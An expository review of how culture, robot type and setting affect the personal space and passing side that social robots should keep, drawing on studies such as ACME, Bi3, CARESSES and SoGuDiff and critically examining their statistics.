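Researchers who compare cultures usually sort people by country. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* defines cultural background as the values, norms and practices of people born and raised in a certain country. Sorting by country is practical because nearly everyone can say where they grew up, but it doesn't measure anyone's values or norms. Eresha and colleagues, for example, predicted their result from national differences in individualism. They treated German participants as individualistic because Germany is considered an individualistic country, and didn't report how individualistic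 the participants themselves were.

Germany and the Arab countries differ in climate, language, religion, wealth and much else, and any of these traits could explain the 20 cm difference equally well. Recruiting more participants would make the averages more precise but wouldn't show which trait was responsible. Researchers need data from many countries to separate these explanations, as in the 42-country survey.

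Experience with robots is a particularly difficult confound. The comparison of attitudes towards artificial agents notes that Japanese manufacturers supply 45% of the world's robots and that Japanese stories have often portrayed robots as heroes. Since familiarity tends to reduce distance, a Japanese group might stand closer to a robot than an Italian group would, simply because its members had seen more robots. A designer who recorded the closer distance as a Japanese norm would have to revise it once robots became common in Italy.

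Differences in people's circumstances during an experiment can also be mistaken for cultural differences. *PopNavShift* cites evidence that people in a hurry cross at a different speed and accept different gaps. If researchers in one country recorded commuters and those in another recorded shoppers, they would partly be comparing hurried people with unhurried ones. Differences in translation and in who runs the experiment can distort national comparisons in a similar way.

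Broader cultural labels make the problem worse. *Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots* (2021) surveyed 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia about what they wanted from social robots, including their roles and appearance. Preferences differed between the German and Arab participants, and also between countries with similar cultural backgrounds. The questions weren't about distance, so the results don't prove that Egyptians and Saudis want robots to keep different distances. But they are a good reason not to treat 12 Arabs from unnamed countries as representative of the Arab world.

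Some people have ties to more than one country. Bruno and colleagues, who stress that a national cultural identity is not uniform, describe an imaginary user called Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot who moved to Britain at 20. A robot that classified her by birth would use Cypriot averages, and one that classified her by residence would use British ones. An experimenter who wanted clean national groups would probably exclude her, but a robot would still have to choose how close to come to her.

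A better experiment would use the same robot at several sites in each country, and each participant would also meet a human who approached in the same way. The researchers could then subtract each person's distance for the human from their distance for the robot and compare the results across countries. If people everywhere wanted the robot, say, 15 cm farther away than the human, engineers could add a constant to human norms. If the extra distance varied between countries, they would need new measurements for robots. If it varied as much between two cities in one country as between two countries, grouping people by nationality would be of little use.

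## Two datasets recorded in several countries

An engineer can avoid choosing a distance by letting the robot learn from recordings. But the robot then learns the customs of the place where the recordings were made, along with the general skill of moving among people.

The usual argument for having robots learn the norms of public space is that these norms are unwritten. Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation*, therefore consider it difficult to write rules or cost functions for them by hand. Training in simulation doesn't avoid this difficulty, since someone must first write the same norms into the simulated pedestrians. In imitation learning, people demonstrate the behaviour instead. The program receives the robot's sensor readings at each moment and the commands the person controlling it gave, and adjusts itself until its own commands match.

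SCAND, the Austin dataset in which people gave the robots so much extra room, consists of such demonstrations. *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (Karnan, Nair and colleagues, 2022) describes how four people, including two of the researchers, steered two robots for 25 miles around a single campus. In some recordings, the robot keeps to the right of the road. A program trained on them would probably learn to keep right, but it could not learn from the data that people elsewhere keep left.

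A program that learned from this data would also pick up the drivers' habits. Karnan and colleagues trained a neural network to tell two of the drivers apart on the same route, and it identified the right one 74.48% of the time from ten seconds of driving. Guessing would be right about half the time if both drove equally often. With only four drivers, a learning program can't separate their personal habits from how Texans generally behave.

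Suppose someone moves the robot to Japan and it meets a woman who keeps left. The robot steers to its right and she steps to her left, which is the same side of the corridor because they are facing each other. They block each other and may start the "reciprocal dance" seen with early museum robots. *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa* (2024) simulates this dance between two people, and one of its scenarios gives both walkers the same expectation about which side the other will pass on.

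### Where passing sides come from

*Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment in Bordeaux in which 40 people walked up and down a corridor 1.75 m wide. People slightly preferred the right when going round someone who stood still, and the preference was clearly stronger when both people were walking.

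Moussaïd and colleagues explain this as a convention. Two people avoid each other more smoothly if both favour the same side, so once slightly more people favour one side, others tend to adopt it. Because neither side is better at the start, different regions can settle on different sides. They don't think the convention depends directly on car traffic, and mention right-hand walking in parts of Britain. *Collective Information Processing and Pattern Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (2010) adds London to the right-hand places and reports left-hand walking in Japan and Korea, although South Koreans drive on the right. The driving side is therefore a useful first guess, but it can be wrong.

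Individuals don't follow the convention strictly either. *Go left or right?* (2019) found that 68.75% of detours went to the right, and most participants sometimes chose the other side. In a Japanese corridor, *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019) found that between 53% and 63% of walkers turned left to avoid a box, so a robot that assumed every Japanese pedestrian would go left would often be wrong. The most uneven split was 20 to 12, and 32 coin tosses would produce one at least that uneven about one time in five.

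### How ACME measures passing

*ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint under review, presents recordings from eight sites in five countries. Three sites are American universities, two are in Japan (a university and a science museum), and the others are universities in Singapore, Germany and Spain. People steered seven robots for a total of 29.35 hours, and overhead cameras recorded 43.5 hours of pedestrians. The Spanish team had no overhead camera, so the results on pedestrians cover four countries.

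Tracking software followed each person in the overhead video, and the researchers checked and corrected the tracks. They used markers or measured points on the ground to convert image positions to floor positions in metres. For the analysis of passing, they kept only people whose average speed was above 0.5 m per second.

For every pair who came within 4 m of each other, they then found the moment when the two were closest and noted where one person was relative to the other's walking direction. If two people walk towards each other and both keep right, each has the other on the left as they pass. So if the closest points are more often on the left, people more often keep right.

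Marpally and colleagues used the same closest points to calculate distances, grouping the points by direction and averaging the distance in each group. They measured between the tracked points, so roughly from centre to centre. The resulting curve around the walker shows how far away other people were, on average, when they came closest in front, at the side or behind.

### What ACME found

The passing side mostly followed the local driving side. People in Bonn and in Michigan's open spaces strongly tended to pass on the right, as did people in the corridors at all three American universities. In Singapore and at the Japanese museum, people tended to pass on the left in open spaces and wide corridors, but less so in narrow corridors. The pattern was weaker at the crowded Asian sites, where people were following one another, so far more of the closest points lay directly in front of or behind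 them.

The pattern can be weaker even where the convention is just as strong, because the 4 m rule also counts followers and friends walking side by side, who have no passing side. Suppose 80 of 100 oncoming pairs pass on the left, and a crowd adds 100 pairs walking in the same direction, half to each side. The share on the left falls to 65%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Counting only people who walk towards each other would remove this problem, but the effects of crowding and country would still be hard to separate because all the crowded sites were in Asia.

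In open spaces, the distance in front of people was similar across countries, though slightly shorter in Germany and slightly longer in the United States. This is weak evidence that people in these countries want the same personal space, because the frontal average doesn't measure how close people let someone approach. When two people walk towards each other and pass, they are closest when side by side. The closest point is in front mainly when one person follows another or crosses ahead.

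The 4 m cut-off also affects the averages. Points scattered at random over a circle with a radius of 4 m are on average 2.67 m from its centre, in every direction, and points scattered at random along a 4 m line are on average 2 m from its end. In corridors in the United States and Singapore, the average distance in front was between these two values, at close to 2.5 m. With a cut-off of 3 m, the random averages would drop to 2 m and 1.5 m, and the measured averages would fall as well. The 2.5 m average therefore largely reflects the researchers' cut-off, which makes it a poor value to program into a robot as the local personal space.

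People were closer together sideways in corridors than in open spaces. Marpally and colleagues warn against attributing differences in sideways distance to culture, because corridors with the same label can differ in width. Their label "wide corridor" means room for four or five pedestrians. If each pedestrian takes up 50 cm, the corridor is 2 to 2.5 m wide, so the centres of two people passing can be at most 1.5 m apart in the narrowest such corridor and 2 m apart in the widest. Corridor width alone could therefore produce a difference of up to half a metre between two countries.

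The walking-speed data have a similar problem. Speed changed little between open spaces and corridors at the same site, and the researchers conclude that culture and the general character of a place matter more than layout. But people walked fastest in Bonn, where all the recordings were outdoors, and in Singapore, where many were. They walked slowly in the museum, where they were looking at exhibits. The character of the place alone could explain these differences.

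The robots' recordings can also mislead a learning program. The robots in Singapore and Spain, which people steered remotely, said things like "Excuse me" much more often than the suitcase-shaped robots in Japan, even though the two pairs of sites recorded similar amounts of driving. A program might infer that a robot in Japan should keep quiet. Marpally and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that pedestrians in Japan responded to the person holding the suitcase's handle, who was good at moving through crowds.

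### Predictors in unfamiliar places

A robot that has learned to predict people's movements in one place may also predict badly in another. In *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (2024), participants in Japan walked slightly faster than those in Germany but waited for larger gaps in traffic. A predictor trained only on the German data would probably predict that pedestrians in Japan will start crossing sooner than they do.

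Marpally and colleagues tested five predictors trained on ETH/UCY, two small, mostly outdoor collections of pedestrian recordings long used as a standard test. Each predictor was given 3.2 seconds of a person's path and made 20 guesses about the next 4.8 seconds. The table gives the average error in the person's final position, counting only the best of the 20 guesses.

| Predictor | ETH/UCY (m) | ACME, everyone (m) | ACME, moving people only (m) |
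|---|---|---|---|
| SocialGAN | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| AgentFormer | 0.47 | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| SGNet | 0.48 | 0.74 | 1.39 |
| TUTR | 0.44 | 0.59 | 1.09 |
| MoFlow | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.06 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because nearly everyone in ETH/UCY is moving and it is easy to predict that a standing person will stay still. Every predictor's error at least doubled for moving people. An error of 1 m is more than the usual distance between two pedestrians passing each other. A robot that has to act on a single prediction would usually have an even larger error.

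The predictors transfer poorly to ACME, but these errors aren't evidence that culture is the reason. Marpally and colleagues report one figure for all countries together, and ACME also differs from the older recordings in its buildings, crowds and activities. Their test of ViNT, a program that steers a robot from camera images, suggests that any kind of unfamiliar data may increase the error. ViNT's final position was off by 0.46 m on SCAND, which was part of its training data, 0.85 m on ACME, and 0.83 m on the recordings Nguyen and colleagues made of people walking with sensors. Comparing errors country by country, in similar spaces with similar crowds, would better test the effect of culture.

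### Bi3 and the model that changed places

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Bi3*, controlled much more of the situation. They had 74 people work in pairs beside a robot, either in Ann Arbor, Michigan, or in Toulouse. Each pair fetched blocks from tables around a square workspace 3.5 m across and built towers with them, while the robot drove between the same tables at up to 0.3 m per second. Each pair did this five times. The robot's controller, which included a penalty for entering personal space, stayed the same, but it used a different model each time to predict where people would go.

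After each round, participants rated on a nine-point scale how aggressive, awful, awkward, dangerous, scary and strange the robot was. The average of the six ratings is the discomfort score. The table gives the mean scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | How it predicts people's movements | Michigan | Toulouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | Ignores people altogether | 2.79 (1.07) | 3.12 (1.60) |
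| Static | Assumes they will stay where they are | 2.73 (1.06) | 2.42 (1.49) |
| Constant velocity | Assumes they will keep their speed and direction | 2.87 (1.14) | 2.35 (1.05) |
| CoHAN | Plans everyone's paths together, assuming people help to avoid collisions | 2.95 (1.50) | 3.20 (1.56) |
| HST | Uses a neural network trained on recorded pedestrians | 3.00 (1.38) | 2.28 (1.18) |

The Human Scene Transformer (HST) had the highest mean discomfort in Michigan and the lowest in Toulouse. This doesn't necessarily mean that Americans dislike the way of moving that the French like best.

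The ranking in Michigan is too uncertain to support this. Participants there could withhold their survey answers, and only 17 of the 34 shared them, compared with all 40 in Toulouse. With 17 people and a standard deviation of 1.38, chance would typically shift HST's mean by 0.33. All five Michigan means lie within 0.27 of each other, so a different 17 people could easily have put HST in the middle or at the bottom. The 17 who shared their answers may also have felt differently about the robot than the 17 who didn't.

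The difference between the two cities for HST is 0.72. Its 95% interval, calculated from the figures in the table, runs from about −0.07 to 1.51, which includes zero. This interval is slightly too narrow because the calculation treats two people who worked in the same session as independent.

There is probably some difference between the sites. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) analysed 80 people from the same series of experiments, 40 at each site, and found significantly higher discomfort in Michigan across the five models. But the Michigan group met a Stretch, which is about 33 cm wide and weighs 24.5 kg, while the Toulouse group met a PR2, which is twice as wide and weighs 226.8 kg.

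People in Toulouse more often gave way when the PR2 stood between them and a table, while people in Michigan more often ignored the Stretch and reached around it to place their blocks. The Stretch then got stuck near the tables and kept blocking people, which they found uncomfortable. The ratings for HST fit this explanation. Michigan's scores were higher mainly for "awkward" (5.12 against 3.25) and "strange" (4.35 against 2.60), and slightly lower for "scary" and "awful". A small robot that keeps getting in the way would get much the same pattern of ratings in any country.

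In the larger analysis, the researchers also measured how much people changed course to avoid a collision with the robot. On average, people in Toulouse helped slightly and people in Michigan didn't help at all. Stratton and colleagues suspect this difference came from the size of the robot, since a small machine is easier to ignore than a massive one. Someone who knew only the two nationalities might attribute it to culture instead.

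This difference in behaviour also affected the software's predictions. CoHAN's predictions assume that people will cooperate, and they were off by an average of 1.51 m in Michigan but only 0.95 m in Toulouse. Despite predicting better in Toulouse, CoHAN had the highest discomfort score there.

Age is another possible explanation. Half of the 40 people in Michigan were between 18 and 22, compared with one of the 40 in Toulouse, where 11 were in their thirties. HST's training data alone can't explain why the two groups rated it differently, because both robots used the same network, trained on the same part of ETH/UCY. Stratton and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of the robot, culture and demographics.

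### Separating culture from robot and building

Researchers have held some of these things constant, though not all at once. *PeRoI* (2025) recorded people walking past three different robots, placed one at a time at the same location. Using the same location makes the difference between robots easier to interpret.

Chattaraj, Seyfried and Chakroborty (2009), in *Comparison of Pedestrian Fundamental Diagram Across Cultures*, built the same corridor in Germany and India. Up to 34 people walked round it in single file without overtaking. People walking alone went at almost the same speed in both countries, but in a queue the Indian participants left less room. The researchers fitted a straight line to the distance between one person and the next at each speed. Extending the line to zero speed gives a "minimum personal space" of 36 cm for Germany and 22 cm for India. These distances are measured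 between people's centres, and 22 cm is less than the depth of many people's chests, so the figure is better understood as a result of extending the line than as a distance anyone kept.

The corridors were identical, but the German group included men and women, while the Indian group included only men. *Properties of pedestrians walking in line* (2011) adds a French experiment with a minimum of 45 cm. The difference between France and Germany is more than half as large as the difference between Germany and India, which suggests that groups from the same continent can differ considerably.

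Researchers could separate the effect of culture from that of the robot in Bi3 by repeating the experiment with a Stretch in Toulouse and a PR2 in Ann Arbor. If HST then scored about 3.0 with the Stretch in both cities and about 2.3 with the PR2 in both, the robot would explain the difference. If HST instead scored about 3.0 with both robots in Ann Arbor and about 2.3 with both in Toulouse, something else about the two sites would have to explain it.

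The cause could still be the room, the staff or the people who volunteered, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment at several sites in each country, with the same workspace and participants of similar ages. With a standard deviation of 1.3, they would need about 106 people per group, six times the number who shared their answers in Michigan, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a point.

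To test whether a robot has learned local customs, researchers could train one copy of a program on American recordings and another on Japanese ones, then run both on the same robot in both countries without telling participants which was which. If people in each country preferred the copy trained at home, the robot would have learned something local that matters to them. If participants in both countries preferred the same copy, its recordings probably just contained better driving.

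ACME is a possible starting point because Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and both Japanese sites used the same kind of suitcase robot. But Carnegie Mellon recorded only 1.56 hours of driving, compared with almost nine hours in Japan. The researchers would have to cut the Japanese recordings to the same length. Otherwise, the copy trained on them might drive better simply because it had more training examples.

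## Robots that adjust the norm to the person

A robot trained on local recordings still treats everyone in that place alike. In a care home, a robot meets the same few residents every day, so it can learn over time what each one prefers. CARESSES, a European and Japanese project that began in 2017, applied this idea to a care robot. The researchers gave Pepper, a humanoid about 1.2 m tall, cultural knowledge as a starting point.

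### A first guess from the group

Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017), in *The CARESSES EU-Japan project*, describe two ways of fitting a robot to a culture. Designers can work from the top down, starting with country-level scores such as Hofstede's, or from the bottom up, starting with individuals, which takes a long time or a lot of data. CARESSES combines the two. The robot first bases its behavior on a person's cultural group, then revises its assumptions about them as they express their own preferences.

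The project took its levels of cultural competence from nursing. Cultural awareness is a carer's understanding of her own background, which helps her see the danger of judging everyone by it. Cultural knowledge is what she learns from contact with other groups about their beliefs and problems. Cultural sensitivity means building relationships of trust and respect. Cultural competence is the ability to apply all three when caring for someone.

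A robot has no background of its own to be aware of. In the project's sample conversations, written by nursing experts, "awareness" mostly means recognising what a particular person values. For example, the robot has general knowledge that Greek Cypriots respect age and hierarchy, so it asks the imaginary Mrs Christou whether she would like to be called Kyria Maria. She says yes, which confirms the guess. An example of sensitivity is a robot encouraging a Japanese woman who is nervous about making a video call.

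The robot hugs Mrs Christou straight after saying hello, before it checks its guess about the name. In the script she smiles and hugs it back. A real woman might not, and an unwanted hug is harder to undo than a wrong form of address.

*Culture-Aware Cloud Services for Autonomous* (2020) describes how the robot stores its knowledge in three layers. The first holds everything that might matter in a conversation in any culture, such as habits, values and objects. The second holds information about particular cultures, and the third about the individual. *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* (2021) explains that much of the third layer is empty at the first meeting, and that the robot fills it by observing the person and asking questions.

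Each topic has a "likeliness" between 0 and 1, the probability that the person feels positively about it. In an example from *Sustainable Cloud Services for Verbal Interaction with Embodied Agents* (2022), the robot may at first assume that an English person would rather talk about tea than coffee, and an Italian the reverse. The same topics are available to everyone, so an English coffee drinker can correct the robot.

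### Turning a nationality into a distance

In *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic*, Bruno, Mastrogiovanni and colleagues (2018), some of whom also worked on CARESSES, wrote a rule that turns a country's score on Hofstede's individualism scale, which runs from 0 to 100, into a conversation distance. The distance always lies between 45 cm and 1.2 m, the limits of Hall's personal zone. A clustering program first sorted the scores of 110 countries into a low group and a high group with a gradual boundary, so a country in the middle belongs partly to both. Under the rule, the robot should stand close if the score is low, far away if it is high, and at a blend of the two distances for countries in between.

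The average score for Arab countries, 38, gives a distance of 69.9 cm, and Germany's score of 67 gives 100.7 cm. The researchers consider this consistent with the experiment with Nao robots, in which Arabs stood 66 cm away on average and Germans 86 cm. The Arab figure is close, but the German one is 15 cm too large. Arabs have the shorter distance in both cases because the researchers built that order into the rule, partly based on the same experiment. The 42-country survey would have been a harder test, because Saudis in it wanted 29 cm more room from strangers than Germans did, while the rule makes the robot stand 31 cm closer to Arabs than to Germans.

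A second version of the rule adds gender and gives 64 cm for an Arab woman, 85 cm for a German woman, 88 cm for an Arab man and 109 cm for a German man. Being a man adds about 24 cm, slightly more than being German does. The researchers started from a qualitative claim that men keep larger distances, so the 24 cm depends on how they defined "close", "medium" and "far". In the 42-country survey, however, women wanted slightly more room than men. Bruno and colleagues computed all these distances in software and didn't test them on people.

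### The care-home trial

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested the finished care robot in 2019 in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. *The CARESSES study protocol* had set a target of 45 residents, 15 each from the English, Indian and Japanese cultures. Of the 33 who completed the trial, 15 identified as English, 15 as Indian and only 3 as Japanese. They were aged 65 to 98, and two thirds were women.

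The researchers randomly assigned residents to a fully culturally competent robot, a more limited version or no robot. Of those who finished, 12 had the full robot, 11 had the limited one and 10 had none. Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks and didn't know which version they had.

The full robot started with a store of knowledge matched to the resident's culture. With an English resident, it might wave and bring up football or the Second World War. The limited robot had a smaller, general store, so it might greet the same resident with a bow and ask about sumo wrestling. In the second week, both versions adapted to what residents had told them, but only the full robot generalized from it. If a resident said she liked sumo, it would infer that she might like other aspects of Japanese culture.

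Neither version adapted its distance. At the start of a session, the robot stood within 3 feet (91 cm) of the resident, who could then say how close it should be. For safety, it stayed in that place and only turned to face the resident. Letting the resident choose is a good way to set the distance when the person can speak and the robot doesn't travel, but it doesn't test the idea of adapting distance to culture.

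The table gives the main average scores.

| Measure | Full robot | Limited robot | No robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing, before and after (out of 100) | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Loneliness, before and after (8 to 32, lower is better) | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
| Perceived cultural competence, after one and two weeks (out of 28) | 20.8 → 22.4 | 19.5 → 21.3 | – |

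Residents with the full robot did significantly better on emotional wellbeing than residents with no robot (p = .019). Most of that difference comes from the 15-point drop among the ten people without one. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have been disappointed to see their neighbours get a robot. The researchers compared these two groups on 12 outcomes, and a p-value of .019 would not be significant after a strict correction for that many tests. Changes in loneliness were not significant.

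Both robots learned about the individual, so testing whether a cultural starting point helps requires comparing them. Residents rated the full robot's cultural competence 1.4 points higher after the first week, when its head start should have mattered most, and 1.2 points higher after the second. The published standard deviations give a 95% interval of about −2.6 to 5.4 for the first difference. The researchers would have needed roughly 180 residents with each robot for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-point difference. Even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to the cultural starting point, because the full robot also had more to talk about.

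The reported mental health comparisons between the two robots are also inconclusive. In their discussion, Papadopoulos and colleagues give a p-value of .065 for the full robot against the limited one on overall mental health, but their table gives the same statistics for the full robot against no robot. The trial therefore provides weak evidence that a robot improves residents' mood, and hardly any evidence about whether cultural first guesses help.

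### What one observation changes

Suppose a robot adapted its distance the way the CARESSES robot adapts its conversation. It would start with a cultural prior, a first guess based on the average for the person's group. Using the figures from the Nao experiment, the prior would be 86 cm for a German (standard deviation 26 cm) and 66 cm for an Arab (standard deviation 20 cm). The robot then sees the person walk up and stop 60 cm away.

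One stop is an imperfect guide to what someone prefers, because the same person will stop a little closer on some days than on others. Say that this error has a standard deviation of 15 cm. If preferences and errors both follow bell curves, the best way to combine the guess with the observation is

new estimate = prior + k · (observed distance − prior), where k = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the prior and e is that of the error. For the German, k is 676/901, or 0.75, so the robot moves its estimate three quarters of the way from 86 cm to 60 cm, which gives about 66 cm. For the Arab, k is 400/625, or 0.64, and the estimate falls from 66 cm to about 62 cm. A single observation has shrunk the 20 cm gap between the two estimates to about 4 cm. A second stop at 60 cm would reduce it to 2.4 cm, and five stops would reduce it to 1 cm.

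The priors carry so little weight because individuals within each group differ so much. The small sample behind the German average (12 people) matters much less, since allowing for it would raise the prior's standard deviation only from 26 cm to about 27 cm.

The gap doesn't always close this quickly. If the person had stopped at 110 cm, the estimates would be 104 cm and 94 cm, still 10 cm apart. If the error were 40 cm instead of 15 cm, a stop at 60 cm would leave a gap of more than 13 cm. Repeated observations don't help much if they all share the same error, as they would if the robot always met this person in a narrow corridor.

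A robot that does the approaching also learns less than the formula suggests. If it comes closer than the person likes, she will probably step back, which shows roughly where her limit is. If it stops too far away, she may just put up with it. A German who would be happy at 60 cm could talk to a robot at 86 cm for months, and the robot would treat the lack of complaint as evidence that the distance was right, unless it sometimes asked her or let her approach it.

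### Stereotypes and starting guesses

The Conversation's *Why robots can be culturally insensitive* describes a CARESSES robot asking an elderly British man what was the most difficult thing he and his family went through in the Second World War. He answers that his father was in the Royal Air Force and that they didn't see him for almost four years. Because the man was British, and perhaps because of his age, the robot had raised what may have been one of the most traumatic experiences of his life.

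Critics usually object that such a robot stereotypes people. In *Diversity-aware social robots meet people* (2022), CARESSES researchers reply that their robot treats cultural knowledge as probabilistic. A Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, connects what is true of a group with what may or may not be true of someone who identifies with it. The robot updates these probabilities with everything it learns from conversation or observation, so it can always find that a person differs from her group. A defender could add that a robot needs a starting guess because it has to stand somewhere when it first meets someone.

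Adjusting the norm to the person works well against the complaint that stereotypes are inaccurate when the robot is choosing a distance, since one decent observation removes most of the error. It does little for the man who was asked about the war, because the robot could correct its guess only after he had heard the question. The person bears the harm of a wrong guess, which is much greater for a painful memory or an unwanted hug than for a cup of tea.

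Needing a starting guess also doesn't mean a robot should base it on nationality. If a robot met equal numbers of Germans and Arabs, a single prior for everyone would have a mean of 76 cm and a standard deviation of about 25 cm. After seeing someone stop at 60 cm, the robot would estimate 64 cm, within about 2 cm of both estimates that used nationality. Even before the first observation, knowing the person's group would reduce the typical error only from about 25 cm to about 23 cm.

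That is a small benefit, and the robot has to classify people to get it. In the care-home trial, residents said which culture they identified with. A delivery robot on a pavement would have to guess from someone's face, clothes or accent, which many people would find offensive even if the guess were right. It would also make mistakes. If it mistook a German for an Arab, it would start out 20 cm too close, and it might not meet that person again to make up for the mistake.

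A group prior is more useful when groups differ a lot and their members differ little. This is true of language, so a robot in a Japanese care home should clearly start by speaking Japanese. Preferred distance varies mostly within groups, with perhaps 15 to 20% of the variation lying between them. A robot would therefore probably do better to start at the same cautious distance with everyone and adjust it quickly, or to ask people what they prefer.

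### SoGuDiff: four settings for a planner

Once a robot has estimated what someone prefers, an engineer would have to retune the cost weights or retrain the robot before most planners could act on the estimate. The navigation system in *SoGuDiff*, from September 2026, has four settings that an operator can change while the robot is running: how much distance the robot keeps, which side it passes on, how readily it gives way and how carefully it avoids splitting groups. Each setting runs from −1 to +1. For the passing side, −1 means left and +1 means right, and for the others a higher value means more considerate behaviour.

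The planner is a diffusion model, the kind of program that many image generators use. In training, the researchers add random noise to example paths, and the program learns to predict that noise. To plan, the program starts from pure noise and removes the noise it predicts, step by step, until a path is left.

The new planner learned from examples produced by a conventional planner, not by people. For each scene, the conventional planner generated many candidate paths and kept several that scored well on a cost function covering personal space, passing side, collisions ahead and groups. The distance setting changes the size of the personal space in that cost function, from about 0.5 m at −1 through 1.2 m at 0 to 3.7 m at +1. These distances are roughly the outer limits of Hall's intimate, personal and social zones, so the new planner learned Hall's distances indirectly.

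Each example varied only one of the four settings. To combine them, the program predicts the noise once from the scene alone and once more for each setting in use, then adds up the differences:

guided prediction = scene + Σ wᵢ · (scene with setting i − scene)

The weights wᵢ always add up to 5, so a setting used alone has its effect multiplied by five, while four settings used together get a weight of 1.25 each. The program generates five paths in this way and selects one by its progress, smoothness and risk of collision. A separate step then adjusts the path so that the robot's wheels can follow it and the robot has the clearance it needs. If that fails, the robot stops.

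The researchers tested the planner in simulation among pedestrians who avoided one another but ignored the robot. In 500 random crowd scenes with all settings at 0, the robot reached its goal in 99% of scenes, took 10.2 seconds on average, and had someone within 1.2 m for 6.7% of the time. Of the ten planners they compared it with, the least intrusive had someone that close for 4.8% of the time but took 11.2 seconds. By varying the distance setting, the researchers got combinations of speed and distance that beat all ten. The comparison is somewhat unfair to three of the ten, which were trained on a robot that can move sideways but tested under the limits of a wheeled one.

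Another 500 scenes had specific layouts such as corridors and head-on encounters. The table shows the results of changing only the distance setting. The passing-side score runs from −1 (always left) to +1 (always right).

| Distance setting | Average distance to the nearest person (m) | Runs that timed out | Passing-side score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.27 | 0% | −0.15 |
| −0.5 | 2.29 | 0% | −0.11 |
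| 0 | 2.38 | 4% | +0.07 |
| +0.5 | 2.75 | 9% | +0.18 |
| +1 | 3.28 | 5% | +0.23 |

The upper half of the scale changes the average distance by 90 cm and the lower half by 11 cm. Preferences such as 66 cm and 86 cm fall in the lower half, at settings of about −0.68 and −0.38 in the cost function behind the training examples. Interpolating from the table, changing the setting from −0.68 to −0.38 would change the average distance by about 3 cm. That average covers the whole trip, including stretches with nobody close by, so the difference at the closest point could well be larger. But an engineer who wanted the robot to leave a particular person 20 cm more room would first have to measure what each setting does.

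Changing the distance also has an unintended effect on which side the robot prefers. The passing-side setting works well on its own, moving the score from −0.71 to +0.76, but it has less effect in combination with other settings. With all four settings at +1, the passing-side score drops to +0.41 and the average distance to 2.87 m. When the researchers set the robot to keep more distance, pass on the left and yield less, the average distance was 2.49 m, barely more than with all settings at 0, and the passing-side score was only −0.25. A designer who combined the settings to match all of a country's norms would therefore get a weaker version of each.

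The researchers also ran the planner on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, which passed people on the left or the right as instructed. They didn't ask anyone how comfortable it was. The planner can change its distance from people, but someone has to choose its settings. The researchers suggest having the planner choose them itself as a next step. CARESSES has a method for working out what a person wants but never applied it to a moving robot's distance.

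### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model, a program trained on images and text that can answer questions about a picture, could supply the missing instruction. VLM-Social-Nav (2025), the prompt-based method that *SoGuDiff* cites, already uses one to score a robot's possible movements. Such a model may recognise situations for which nobody has written a cost function, such as a queue or a family posing for a photograph. An engineer can also use the prompt to ask what would be polite in a particular place, such as Osaka.

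The answer may not reflect how people in Osaka behave. One way to test this would be to show a model the same picture many times, changing only the city in the prompt, and ask for a distance in centimetres. The answers should change with the city but stay much the same when the question is reworded.

Deciding which answers are correct would be harder. If a model predicted that people in Riyadh stand closer together than people in Berlin, its answer would agree with Hall and the Nao experiment but contradict the 42-country survey. Hall's account of contact cultures is well known, so a model trained on large amounts of text could easily repeat it. Agreement with Hall would then show that the training text described the norm, which is weaker evidence than agreement with measurements that were not in that text.

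A robot can still use such an answer as a prior if the engineer is realistic about how far to trust it. Suppose the model's answer is 100 cm and the person stops at 60 cm, with the same 15 cm error as before. If the engineer gives the model's answer a standard deviation of 30 cm, the robot's estimate drops to 68 cm. With a standard deviation of 5 cm, the estimate drops only to 96 cm, and the robot would need to see the same person stop at 60 cm nine times to move the estimate halfway there.

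## When keeping a distance is the wrong behaviour

Knowing exactly how much room a person wants is little help to a robot when there isn't enough space to provide it. A robot that won't come any closer may block the person's way, which can be worse than passing too near.

### The freezing robot problem

In a dense crowd, a planner can rate every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. They studied collision avoidance rather than comfort, but a distance rule can make a robot freeze in much sparser crowds because it puts more of the floor off limits.

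Suppose people are standing at random, one for every two square metres, and each takes up a circle 50 cm across. A robot with a radius of 25 cm can avoid touching them by keeping its centre 50 cm from theirs, which leaves it about 68% of the floor. If it also has to stay out of everyone's intimate zone, by keeping 45 cm between its edge and theirs, the distance between centres rises to 95 cm. That leaves about 24% of the floor, mostly in disconnected pockets.

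In a corridor, one person can be enough to block the same robot. If the corridor is 2 m wide and a woman is walking down the middle towards the robot, her body takes up 50 cm and leaves 75 cm on each side. The robot is 50 cm wide, so even if it drives 5 cm from the wall, it will pass within 20 cm of her. Under a strict 45 cm rule it has no permitted path, so it stops.

Stopping doesn't preserve the distance either. If the robot stops in the middle of the corridor, the woman has a gap of 75 cm to get past it. If she walks down the centre of that gap, she comes within 12.5 cm of the robot, closer than in the pass that the rule prohibited. Someone in a wheelchair 70 cm wide would have 5 cm to spare.

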